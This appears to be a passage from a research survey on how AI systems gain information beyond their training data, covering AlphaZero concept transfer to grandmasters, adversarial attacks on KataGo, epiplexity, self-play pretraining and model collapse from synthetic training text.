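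Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people had missed. AlphaZero's network represents each position as thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a vector, a set of weights for adding up those numbers, whose total helps to explain a plan. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the vector w with the smallest total size of weights that satisfied

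w · h⁺(t) ≥ w · h⁻(t)

at each step t. Here h⁺(t) is the network's internal numbers along the preferred line, and h⁻(t) is the same along a worse one. The total must therefore be at least as high at every step of the plan that AlphaZero chose.

Many of these vectors captured something familiar or applied to only one position. To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions exemplifying a given concept, and trained it on some of those positions. If the concept was real, the early version should also improve on the positions it had not trained on, and by more than it would after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining ones because patterns from AlphaZero's own games did not consistently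 describe them better than patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

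| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 per cent after. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would have left White losing if the pawn had not moved. Chess players already knew about provoking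 weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination of the two was unusual.

The test was small and had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, and that some puzzles may have been harder than others. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The first round is stronger evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar, since world champions with plenty of time found only a quarter of the moves.

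### Human Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied over 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo would have played instead. They rated the human move higher when the difference between the two estimates was smaller.

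By this measure, professionals hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available. They also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, a move that took a game outside all recorded sequences was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was 0.09 points.

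Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorized the programs' moves. When they removed the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Players' moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games are in unrecorded positions by move 21. Players also replied better after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorized sequence would no longer help.

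The study can't prove that the new moves caused the improvement. It also judges play using the same kind of program that the players learned from, so copying a program's mistake would count as progress. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it beat Lee, so not everything that players took from these programs came from self-play alone. Even so, the quality of play was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose suddenly, which makes it likely that the programs had found something in the rules of Go that professionals had not.

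### A ring of stones that self-play missed

Superhuman Go programs also make mistakes that people can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to beat KataGo. Its best method, the cyclic attack, starts by letting KataGo surround a group of stones with a closed ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't recognize the danger until it is too late to save its stones.

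The attack worked even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, thousands of times more than AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

The rules of Go determine how to defend the ring, so self-play could in principle have discovered it. But self-play generates only the kinds of positions that its current players reach. If neither player tries to surround a ring, the network rarely trains on one in danger, and nothing corrects its estimate. More search may not help, because most simulations stop before the capture and rely on the same mistaken network. Playing an opponent that improves at the same rate keeps the games close, but that opponent misjudges the same positions.

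To correct KataGo's misjudgements, its developers added positions from the attacks to its training data. These positions provided information that self-play had not, although it still came from the rules of Go. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a defended version from December 2023. A new cyclic attacker trained against that version won 65 per cent of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

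In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attacker to the training too. The researchers then trained another attacker, which made larger, oblong rings. It won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the extra training had probably made KataGo harder to exploit. But KataGo had learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general rule, while people could handle all of these shapes easily.

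## Cellular automata: patterns made by computation alone

AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess when its designers gave it only the rules and a training procedure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the standard measures of information can't describe what AlphaZero gained from training. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training program is also short. The trained network has tens of millions of weights, but by those measures it holds almost no information beyond the program that produced it.

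Shannon's measure gives this result because it only counts uncertainty, and there is none about weights that anyone could reproduce by running the program again with the same random numbers. The other standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. It applies to a single object x, such as a file, and is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

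K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}.

Here U is a fixed computer that can run any program, p is a program, and |p| is its length in bits. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits. Running a program on some data can raise the data's complexity by at most about the program's length, so AlphaZero's weights are no more complex than the short program that trained them.

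Neither measure accounts for running time. An even shorter program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, and even its first move would take too long to be practical. AlphaZero's weights are useful because they save most of that time.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information for a learner with a time limit. Suppose someone wants to send a data set to a colleague in as few bits as possible. They first send a model, which is a program that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and then the data, encoded with the help of that model. If the model gives the data a probability of p, the second part takes log₂ 1/p bits, which is the same penalty that language models receive in training. The best model P* is the one that minimizes the total,

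|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

among all programs that run within the time limit T. X is the data set and E is the average over the data sets that the source might produce. The length of the best model, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The length of the second part, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy.

A file of one million bits can be described by a model and the file encoded with that model. A 100-bit model that treats every bit as a coin toss leaves the encoded file at 1,000,000 bits, for a total of 1,000,100. A 50,000-bit model that finds patterns shortens the encoded file to 700,000 bits, for a total of 750,000. A 300,000-bit model shortens it to 600,000 bits, but the total is 900,000. If these are the only models fast enough, the second is the best because it gives the smallest total, so the file has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 700,000 bits. Epiplexity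 measures the structure that is worth learning, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that just repeats has little of either. Computation alone can produce apparent randomness, as in a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. If a generator turns 128 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy is still at most 128 bits. But nobody without the seed can predict the string in a reasonable time, so to them it looks like a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the generator is secure, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to constant.

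It is harder to prove that computation can produce structure. Finzi and colleagues showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow with the length of the data, but their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

### The area under a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much each one absorbs from the data. The simplest estimate comes from the loss curve, which plots the average penalty per token as training proceeds. Epiplexity is roughly the area under this curve and above its final value:

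Σᵢ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

where Zᵢ is the training data at step i, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on Zᵢ, and P_M is the final network. If the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per token to 0.6 over a million tokens, the area is half of 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 200,000 bits. If it falls just as far within the first 10,000 tokens and then stays flat, the area is 2,000 bits. Pure noise gives an area of zero because the loss never falls.

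Finzi and colleagues call this area estimate crude. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not itself a bound, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit. They also use a stricter method that is usually two to ten times slower. It trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions at each step. The area estimate tends to be several times larger, but the two methods ranked data sets similarly in their tests. Both estimates depend on the type of network and how well it is tuned.

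### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs read as a binary number.

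Under rule 54, a 0 becomes a 1 if at least one of its neighbors is 1, and a 1 stays a 1 only if both its neighbors are 0. If a row of zeros contains a single 1, that cell stays 1 in the first step because both its neighbors are 0, and those neighbors become 1 because they are next to it, which makes three 1s in a row. In the second step, all three become 0 because each is next to another 1, and the cells on either side of the group become 1. The table continues this for two more steps and shows two other rules from the same starting row, with the ends of the row joined.

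| Step | Rule 15 | Rule 30 | Rule 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `00000100000` | `00000100000` | `00000100000` |
| 1 | `11111101111` | `00001110000` | `00001110000` |
| 2 | `00000001000` | `00011001000` | `00010001000` |
| 3 | `11111111011` | `00110111100` | `00111011100` |
| 4 | `00000000010` | `01100100010` | `01000100010` |

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. They first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row to get past the atypical early patterns, and measured the information in a data set of 100 million tokens. The earlier row completely determines the later one, so by Shannon's measure the later row adds no information under any of the rules. The networks' results nevertheless differed greatly between rules.

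Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbor's value. After 48 steps, every cell has the value that was originally 48 places to its left, because an even number of reversals cancels out. The networks learned this quickly, and both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy were low.

The networks made no progress on rule 30. The time-bounded entropy was as high as it could be, and there was no measurable epiplexity. The randomness was only apparent and depended on the number of steps. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 perfectly but could not fully learn to recover the starting row from the result.

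With rule 54, the loss kept falling during training as the networks learned more structure. Some of the later row remained unpredictable, but the epiplexity was high. The programs for rules 30 and 54 have nearly the same length and running time, so the amount of computation does not determine how much there is to learn from the result.

### More structure than the program that made the data

A network can also need more structure than the program that generated its data, for example when it has to work back from results to causes, which is called induction. Finzi and colleagues take an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The murderer's name in the final chapter of a mystery, like the blood test result in a medical report, is harder to predict than to write, because the writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

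To test this, they ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the network. The generating program only applies the rule and deletes some cells, but the network has to infer the missing ones, which have 32 possible combinations when five are hidden. The network reached the best possible loss each time, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if it tried every combination and eliminated those that did not match the part of the result it had already seen. The epiplexity also increased as more cells were hidden.

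A second test used random sequences of eight symbols. A program drew each symbol using a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another. When the network was given only part of the table, it learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from how often symbols had followed one another earlier in the sequence, a method the generating program did not contain. Epiplexity was higher when the network had part of the table than when it had all or none of it, because the network then needed both methods.

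The other way is emergence, where a simple rule produces larger patterns with regular behavior of their own. Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that move along the row and change when they collide. A network that lacks the compute to work through 64 steps may be able to predict the result from the gliders and their collisions. The description of these patterns is longer than the rule itself, because there are many of them to learn.

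Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the 64th step directly with networks that wrote out the row after every fourth step. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that worked in stages suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the rule and could apply it repeatedly. The researchers measured losses and code lengths, so the idea that the direct networks used gliders is an interpretation.

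This helps explain AlphaZero's weights. The exact method for chess is short but far too slow, so the network must learn many patterns that approximate the method's results. Such approximations can fail, as KataGo's did when an attacker surrounded its ring of stones.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for anything else, but Finzi and colleagues found one case where it seemed to help. They trained networks on Lichess games, with the final board written either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and raised its epiplexity, since the network had to infer how the game had reached that board. After further training on chess tasks, both groups of networks solved puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the board first were better at judging which side was ahead. The idea also fits a comparison of text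 with images. Text had more epiplexity, and training on it is known to help with a wider range of tasks, while over 99 per cent of the information in images looked random.

### Training on programs that another model writes

If simple programs can generate structure worth learning, a system might be able to find such programs itself. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), from Tel Aviv and Stanford universities, trained two small transformers together from random weights. The generator writes short programs, and the learner predicts their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

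The programs use a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. In principle, the language can express any computation, and every string of instructions runs without an error. The program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a cell that starts at 0, then repeatedly outputs the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Programs can read random bytes, so one program can generate many sequences.

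In each round, the computer runs a mixture of new programs, altered versions of successful ones and programs from earlier rounds. The learner trains on the output, and the generator receives a reward for each program. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but the generator could then succeed by adding random bytes. This would be like choosing rule 30 over rule 54. They looked for a reward that would favor sequences the learner could still learn from, and after trying several on a small scale they settled on

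r = |g · (P ⊙ Δ)|.

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on the sequence would change the learner's weights. Δ is the change in the learner's weights since the halfway point of its training so far, and P scales each weight's contribution as the training procedure does. A sequence the learner has already mastered has a gradient close to zero. Random bytes can have a large gradient, but it should point in a direction unrelated to the learner's recent progress. The reward is therefore highest for sequences that extend something the learner has begun to learn.

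By round 512, the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, all with numbers that wrap around after 255. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million programs drawn at random from the same language. They also trained new learners on the output of generators from different stages of training. Data from generators with more training had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on it better predicted real text, sound and images.

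### From self-made sequences to text, images and DNA

The main test was whether the original learners could predict natural data they had never trained on. Cowsik and colleagues converted web text, small photographs, recordings, music, computer code and human DNA into bytes. As they put more computation C into self-play, the loss on each kind of data fell along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

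where E is a floor that more computation doesn't lower, A is a constant and α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times more computation removed about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For images, α was 0.066 or 0.145, depending on the order of the color values, compared with published values of 0.065 to 0.10. DNA was an exception, with 0.435 against published values of 0.01 to 0.06.

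These figures don't show that self-play works as well as real data. The learner's loss falls toward a higher minimum than it would with real data, because its training contains no information about which words exist or what they mean. Cowsik and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on text and DNA. No natural data changed the weights directly, but images, music and sound are a cleaner test because they weren't used to choose the settings.

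A learner can get better at predicting English from data that contain no English, probably because the test passage supplies the missing information. The learner can look back over up to 4,096 bytes, and self-play may have trained it to detect repetitions and other patterns in any input. It could also learn simple tasks from examples alone. After enough examples, it reversed strings with almost perfect accuracy. On sums, it first output common bytes, then copied bytes from the examples, and after about eight examples added correctly.

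The choice of programs mattered, since a learner trained on random programs from the same language improved much more slowly than the self-play learner. Another learner, trained on sentences from artificial grammars, did better than the self-play learner on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. People supplied the grammars, which suited language, while self-play found patterns that were useful more widely.

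Cowsik and colleagues also used a self-play learner as the starting point for training on real data. It needed 421 million tokens of images, compared with 588 million for a network that started with random weights. For sound, it needed 320 million tokens compared with 496 million. The difference in loss had mostly disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last in a large language model. Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, called it a proof of concept in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*.

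The researchers distinguish universal structure, which many kinds of data share, from contingent information, which is specific to one world. Self-play can supply universal structure, but contingent information has to come from contact with that world. In this report's terms, the learner gained derived information but no observed information.

### Language models as lossy compressors

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) emphasize that limit more in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that computation can make more of the available information accessible to a learner with limited resources, but can't add information about an external mechanism.

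The title refers to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that inspired the self-play study. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and weights a program of length ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ), so that short programs count most. No computer can carry it out exactly. Zenil and colleagues argue that learning to predict the next token doesn't amount to Solomonoff induction, because the training only fits the probabilities in the data. They consider what a language model does with its corpus closer to lossy compression, which keeps an approximation of the input.

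Researchers tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, on sequences from a set of 177,591 small programs, and compared them with a simple code that ignores how complex the programs are. A predictor that mixes many methods and gives this code a weight of 10 per cent always assigns the correct sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it can fall behind the code by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128, so these models did not behave like such a mixture. The result is weaker evidence about the self-play learner, which trained on the output of programs from a generator whose training kept it close to a distribution that favors short programs.

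Zenil et al. and Finzi et al. both accept the data processing inequality and agree that computation changes what a limited learner can use, but they describe the change differently. To Finzi et al., a network that has learned patterns from rule 54 has gained information that computation created. Zenil et al. would say that information already present has become accessible. No experiment could settle the disagreement, since both descriptions predict the same losses.

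The disagreement is more substantial for models trained on their own output. Zenil and colleagues argue that a model trained to reproduce its predecessor's output can at best reproduce it, and that any other change counts as an improvement only by some independent standard, such as a measurement or a proof checker. Finzi and colleagues emphasize that a learner may have to build more structure than its source contains, and may be able to reuse that structure elsewhere. Both can be right about rule 54. A network that predicts the rule's gliders has learned something that isn't written in the rule, but its predictions can never be better than the results of running the rule.

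The self-play study is a partial counterexample to the more pessimistic view, because its learner became better at predicting real data without training on any. But an interpreter ran every program exactly, so the learner trained on correct sequences whatever the two models predicted, and did not learn only from its own output. The generator's reward measured only the learner's progress on these sequences, so the researchers needed real text, images and DNA to test whether that progress was useful elsewhere.

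## Language models trained on text that models wrote

In the self-play study, an interpreter kept the training data correct. Nothing comparable checks an essay by a language model, so a later model that trains on the essay learns its mistakes too. Developers now collect such text from the web unintentionally, and they also generate it on purpose because it is cheaper than human writing. Training each model on the output of earlier ones can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

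### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on model collapse, published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They took OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. This model, generation 0, wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial data set as large as the original. Generation 1 trained on that data set and wrote another for generation 2, and so on up to generation 9.

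The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average penalty in bits, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, an increase of about half a bit per token. When every round included a random tenth of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. Even a perplexity of 28 was far better than OPT-125m's 115 before it trained on the articles.

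The writing deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a muddled history of Revival architecture. Generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations wrote more of what the original model was likely to write, but also some passages it would never have written.

Part of the narrowing probably came from how the models wrote. They used beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial continuations (here, five). A similar preference for likely moves let ChessFormer surpass its human sources by removing many blunders. In an encyclopedia, though, an unlikely continuation may state an unusual fact, and if generation 0 leaves it out, generation 1 isn't trained on it.

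### How a bell curve shrinks

Rare content can disappear even without a preference for likely text. Suppose people's heights follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A simple model of these heights consists of a mean and a variance estimated from 100 people. The model generates 100 new heights, the next model makes its estimates from those, and the process repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the values that make the sample most probable, are

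μ̂ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ̂)².

The estimated mean μ̂ is calculated from the sampled heights, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does. This makes the variance estimate slightly too small on average, with an expected value of (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. With 100 heights, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent in each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. In the original population, one person in 740 is taller than 2 metres. If the mean had stayed the same, the hundredth model would generate a height above 2 metres about once in 2.8 million samples.

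The mean also moves by about 1 cm in the first generation, and after 100 generations the random steps add up to a typical drift of 8 cm. Nothing corrects the drift, because nobody measures any more people.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance stops its expected value from falling with each generation, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent, for example, leaves 99 per cent of it. The variance therefore shrinks in most chains of models, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average from falling.

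Larger samples slow the process. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that the standard deviation falls to roughly zero after about n generations, where n is the number of samples in each. It also found that the time a model of word frequencies takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next million, and if it is absent, a model that only counts words cannot produce it again.

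By this arithmetic, chance alone would take an impractical number of generations to ruin a model trained on trillions of tokens. Larger samples in each generation would help further. If the sample of heights doubled each time, the expected variance would never fall below about 98 per cent of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that samples must grow faster when the estimates are biased. Real language models do have biases, including a preference for likely text.

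### Keeping the original text

In Shumailov and colleagues' main test, each new data set replaced the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it, because old web pages usually stay online when new ones appear. They trained small language models from random weights on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a data set of the same size for the next model. The table gives the loss on stories the models had not trained on, where lower is better.

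| Model | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, writing at a temperature of 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million weights | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Sampling at a low temperature did severe damage when the models' own stories replaced the original ones, but little harm when the original stories stayed in the training data. The difference was not mainly due to the amount of data, because the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18 when it trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories.

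The models that kept the original stories improved a little, although they received no new information about stories. Another of the team's tests suggests why. With only a fifth of the stories, the first model's loss was 2.56. Adding three rounds of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, while going over the same fifth three times, with no synthetic stories, lowered it to 1.99. One pass had left much of the original text unlearned, and repeating that text helped more than adding the model's imitations.

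Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyzed linear regression, where a model estimates d weights from T noisy examples and then generates the labels for the next model. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected error after n models is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

when each data set replaces the last, and

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

when the data accumulate. The i-th data set makes up only 1/i of the pool at the time it enters, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. After 100 models, the error is 100 times the first model's if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the error is 1.63 times the first model's, and it can never exceed 1.65 times. It also never falls below the first model's error, so in this analysis synthetic data do limited harm but no good.

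Accumulation did not preserve everything in practice. A model that generated pictures of faces kept the main differences between people, but it no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, the team that had trained it called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse, because they reserved the word for errors that keep growing. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and colleagues note that perplexity in the Wikipedia experiment levelled off too, at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They think a complete breakdown is unlikely because developers don't delete their old data, but they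 take the loss of rare content seriously.

### What a small share of synthetic data does

Errors that stay within bounds can still stop a model from improving. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied models trained on ever larger mixtures of real and synthetic data. Suppose y averages 2x in the real data and 2.5x in synthetic data from a flawed model. If a tenth of the data is synthetic, adding more data in the same proportions brings the fitted slope closer to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.05, rather than to 2.

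In general, when there are many examples for each weight, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data are systematically wrong. The first term shrinks as the data grow, but the second remains until the synthetic share goes to zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues write that a synthetic share as small as 1 per cent can cause collapse in this sense. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives their figure as 0.1 per cent, and the formula has no lower limit. Such small shares also have small effects. If σ² and c² are both 1, a share of 1 per cent leaves an error of 0.0001, which matters only at around 10,000 examples per weight. A share of 10 per cent leaves an error of 0.01, which matters at around 100 examples per weight.

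The team also trained language models on mixtures of original children's stories and coherent synthetic ones written by a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Even a moderate share of synthetic stories slowed the improvement from more training text. Based on their theory, the researchers expected this improvement to level off eventually, but their experiments had not yet reached that point.

These results don't give a single safe proportion. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of language to estimate the largest amount of synthetic text that a mixture can contain without eventual collapse, and proves that training only on synthetic text makes collapse unavoidable. Dohmatob and colleagues apply a stricter standard, that error must keep falling toward zero, and find that the best weight for flawed synthetic data approaches zero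 when real data are plentiful. Both analyses assume unfiltered synthetic data, but a developer can remove bad examples before training.

### Choosing which outputs to keep

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterize a matrix, using 200,000 random five-by-five matrices with their correct eigenvalues. On new matrices, its usual answer was within 1 per cent of the truth 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate 60.4 per cent of the time. The candidate it rated most likely was that accurate only 19.2 per cent of the time, so the model often produced a good answer but didn't rank it first.

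The researchers then had the first transformer label new matrices and trained new transformers on the results. A transformer trained on 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times the original number, still did worse than the one that had labeled them. When a verifier removed every answer that was off by more than 1 per cent, accuracy nearly doubled.

A verifier can also be useful if it makes mistakes. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier learns the task perfectly if

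p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

So the verifier must keep more right answers than wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are wrong, a verifier that keeps all the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones leaves 20 right and 16 wrong. The right answers then win the vote, as the better moves did in ChessFormer. If the verifier kept a third of the wrong ones, the classifier would learn the wrong answers.

The team's other experiment used news summaries, for which no exact check exists. They trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They scored each synthetic summary by how many words it shared with the human one. A model trained on the best-scoring eighth of the synthetic summaries did better than one trained on all the human summaries. This verifier was a source of human information, since it compared each output with a human-written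 summary.

In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama 2 selected the summaries it found most predictable, and a model trained on them surpassed the original. Selecting summaries with Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked no better than selecting at random. Feng and colleagues point out that the original model had summarized many articles that weren't in its first training set, so the human writers of those articles had supplied new information.

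A verifier's own knowledge limits how much filtering can improve a model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated filtering by training a model to generate handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, the digits were clearer with filtering and badly degraded without it. In their analysis of linear regression, the model's estimates improved at first but in the long run moved toward what they call the verifier's "knowledge center", so the model ends up with any bias the verifier has.

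### Restating what a text already says

Synthetic text can also help when all its content comes from a document the developers already have. Suppose a web page says, "Ida Krell designed the bridge at Varnholt." Training on this sentence teaches a model to predict the bridge after the designer's name, but gives it no direct practice at naming the designer when asked about the bridge. Rewriting the sentence as a question about who designed the bridge, followed by the answer, gives the model that practice. The rewrite adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it may make the fact easier for a learner with limited computation to learn and use.

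Developers can have a language model rephrase large numbers of web pages as encyclopedia entries, dialogues or exercises. Rewording had only a small benefit in the fictional world of Glimmerhold. A model that rewrites a page may also drop a qualification or add a false detail, and if it gives every page the same style, the corpus loses variety.

EntiGraph, a method that Stanford University researchers published in 2024, goes further than rewording. It is meant for small collections of specialized documents, which mention most facts too rarely for a model to learn them well. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how the document connects them. A document with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so one article can yield more than a thousand new texts. The researchers had GPT-4 write the texts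 and trained a smaller Llama 3 model on them. That model then answered more questions about the documents correctly without access to them, while training on the documents alone had not helped.

Some of the connections may not have been stated in any sentence of the document. By writing them out, GPT-4 did computation that the smaller model would otherwise have to do when it answers a question. But GPT-4 was also more capable and had been trained on much more text, so it could have passed on knowledge that was not in the document.

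Distillation from a larger model is meant to pass on such knowledge. One example is TinyStories, a dataset of stories written entirely by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who used it in their experiments, mention that models with fewer than 10 million weights can learn to write simple, coherent English from it. Their "original" data were therefore already synthetic. The small models gained a great deal of information that was new to them, but the larger models had learned English from human writing.

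### When a training loop is closed

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that synthetic data can improve a model only if the training is "information-open". In "information-closed" training, everything after the initial data comes from the model and from random numbers, while in information-open training a signal from outside the model also shapes the result.

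Their argument extends the data processing inequality. Let X be the facts that determine which answers are correct, D the initial data, S the outside signal and Z the trained model. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D).

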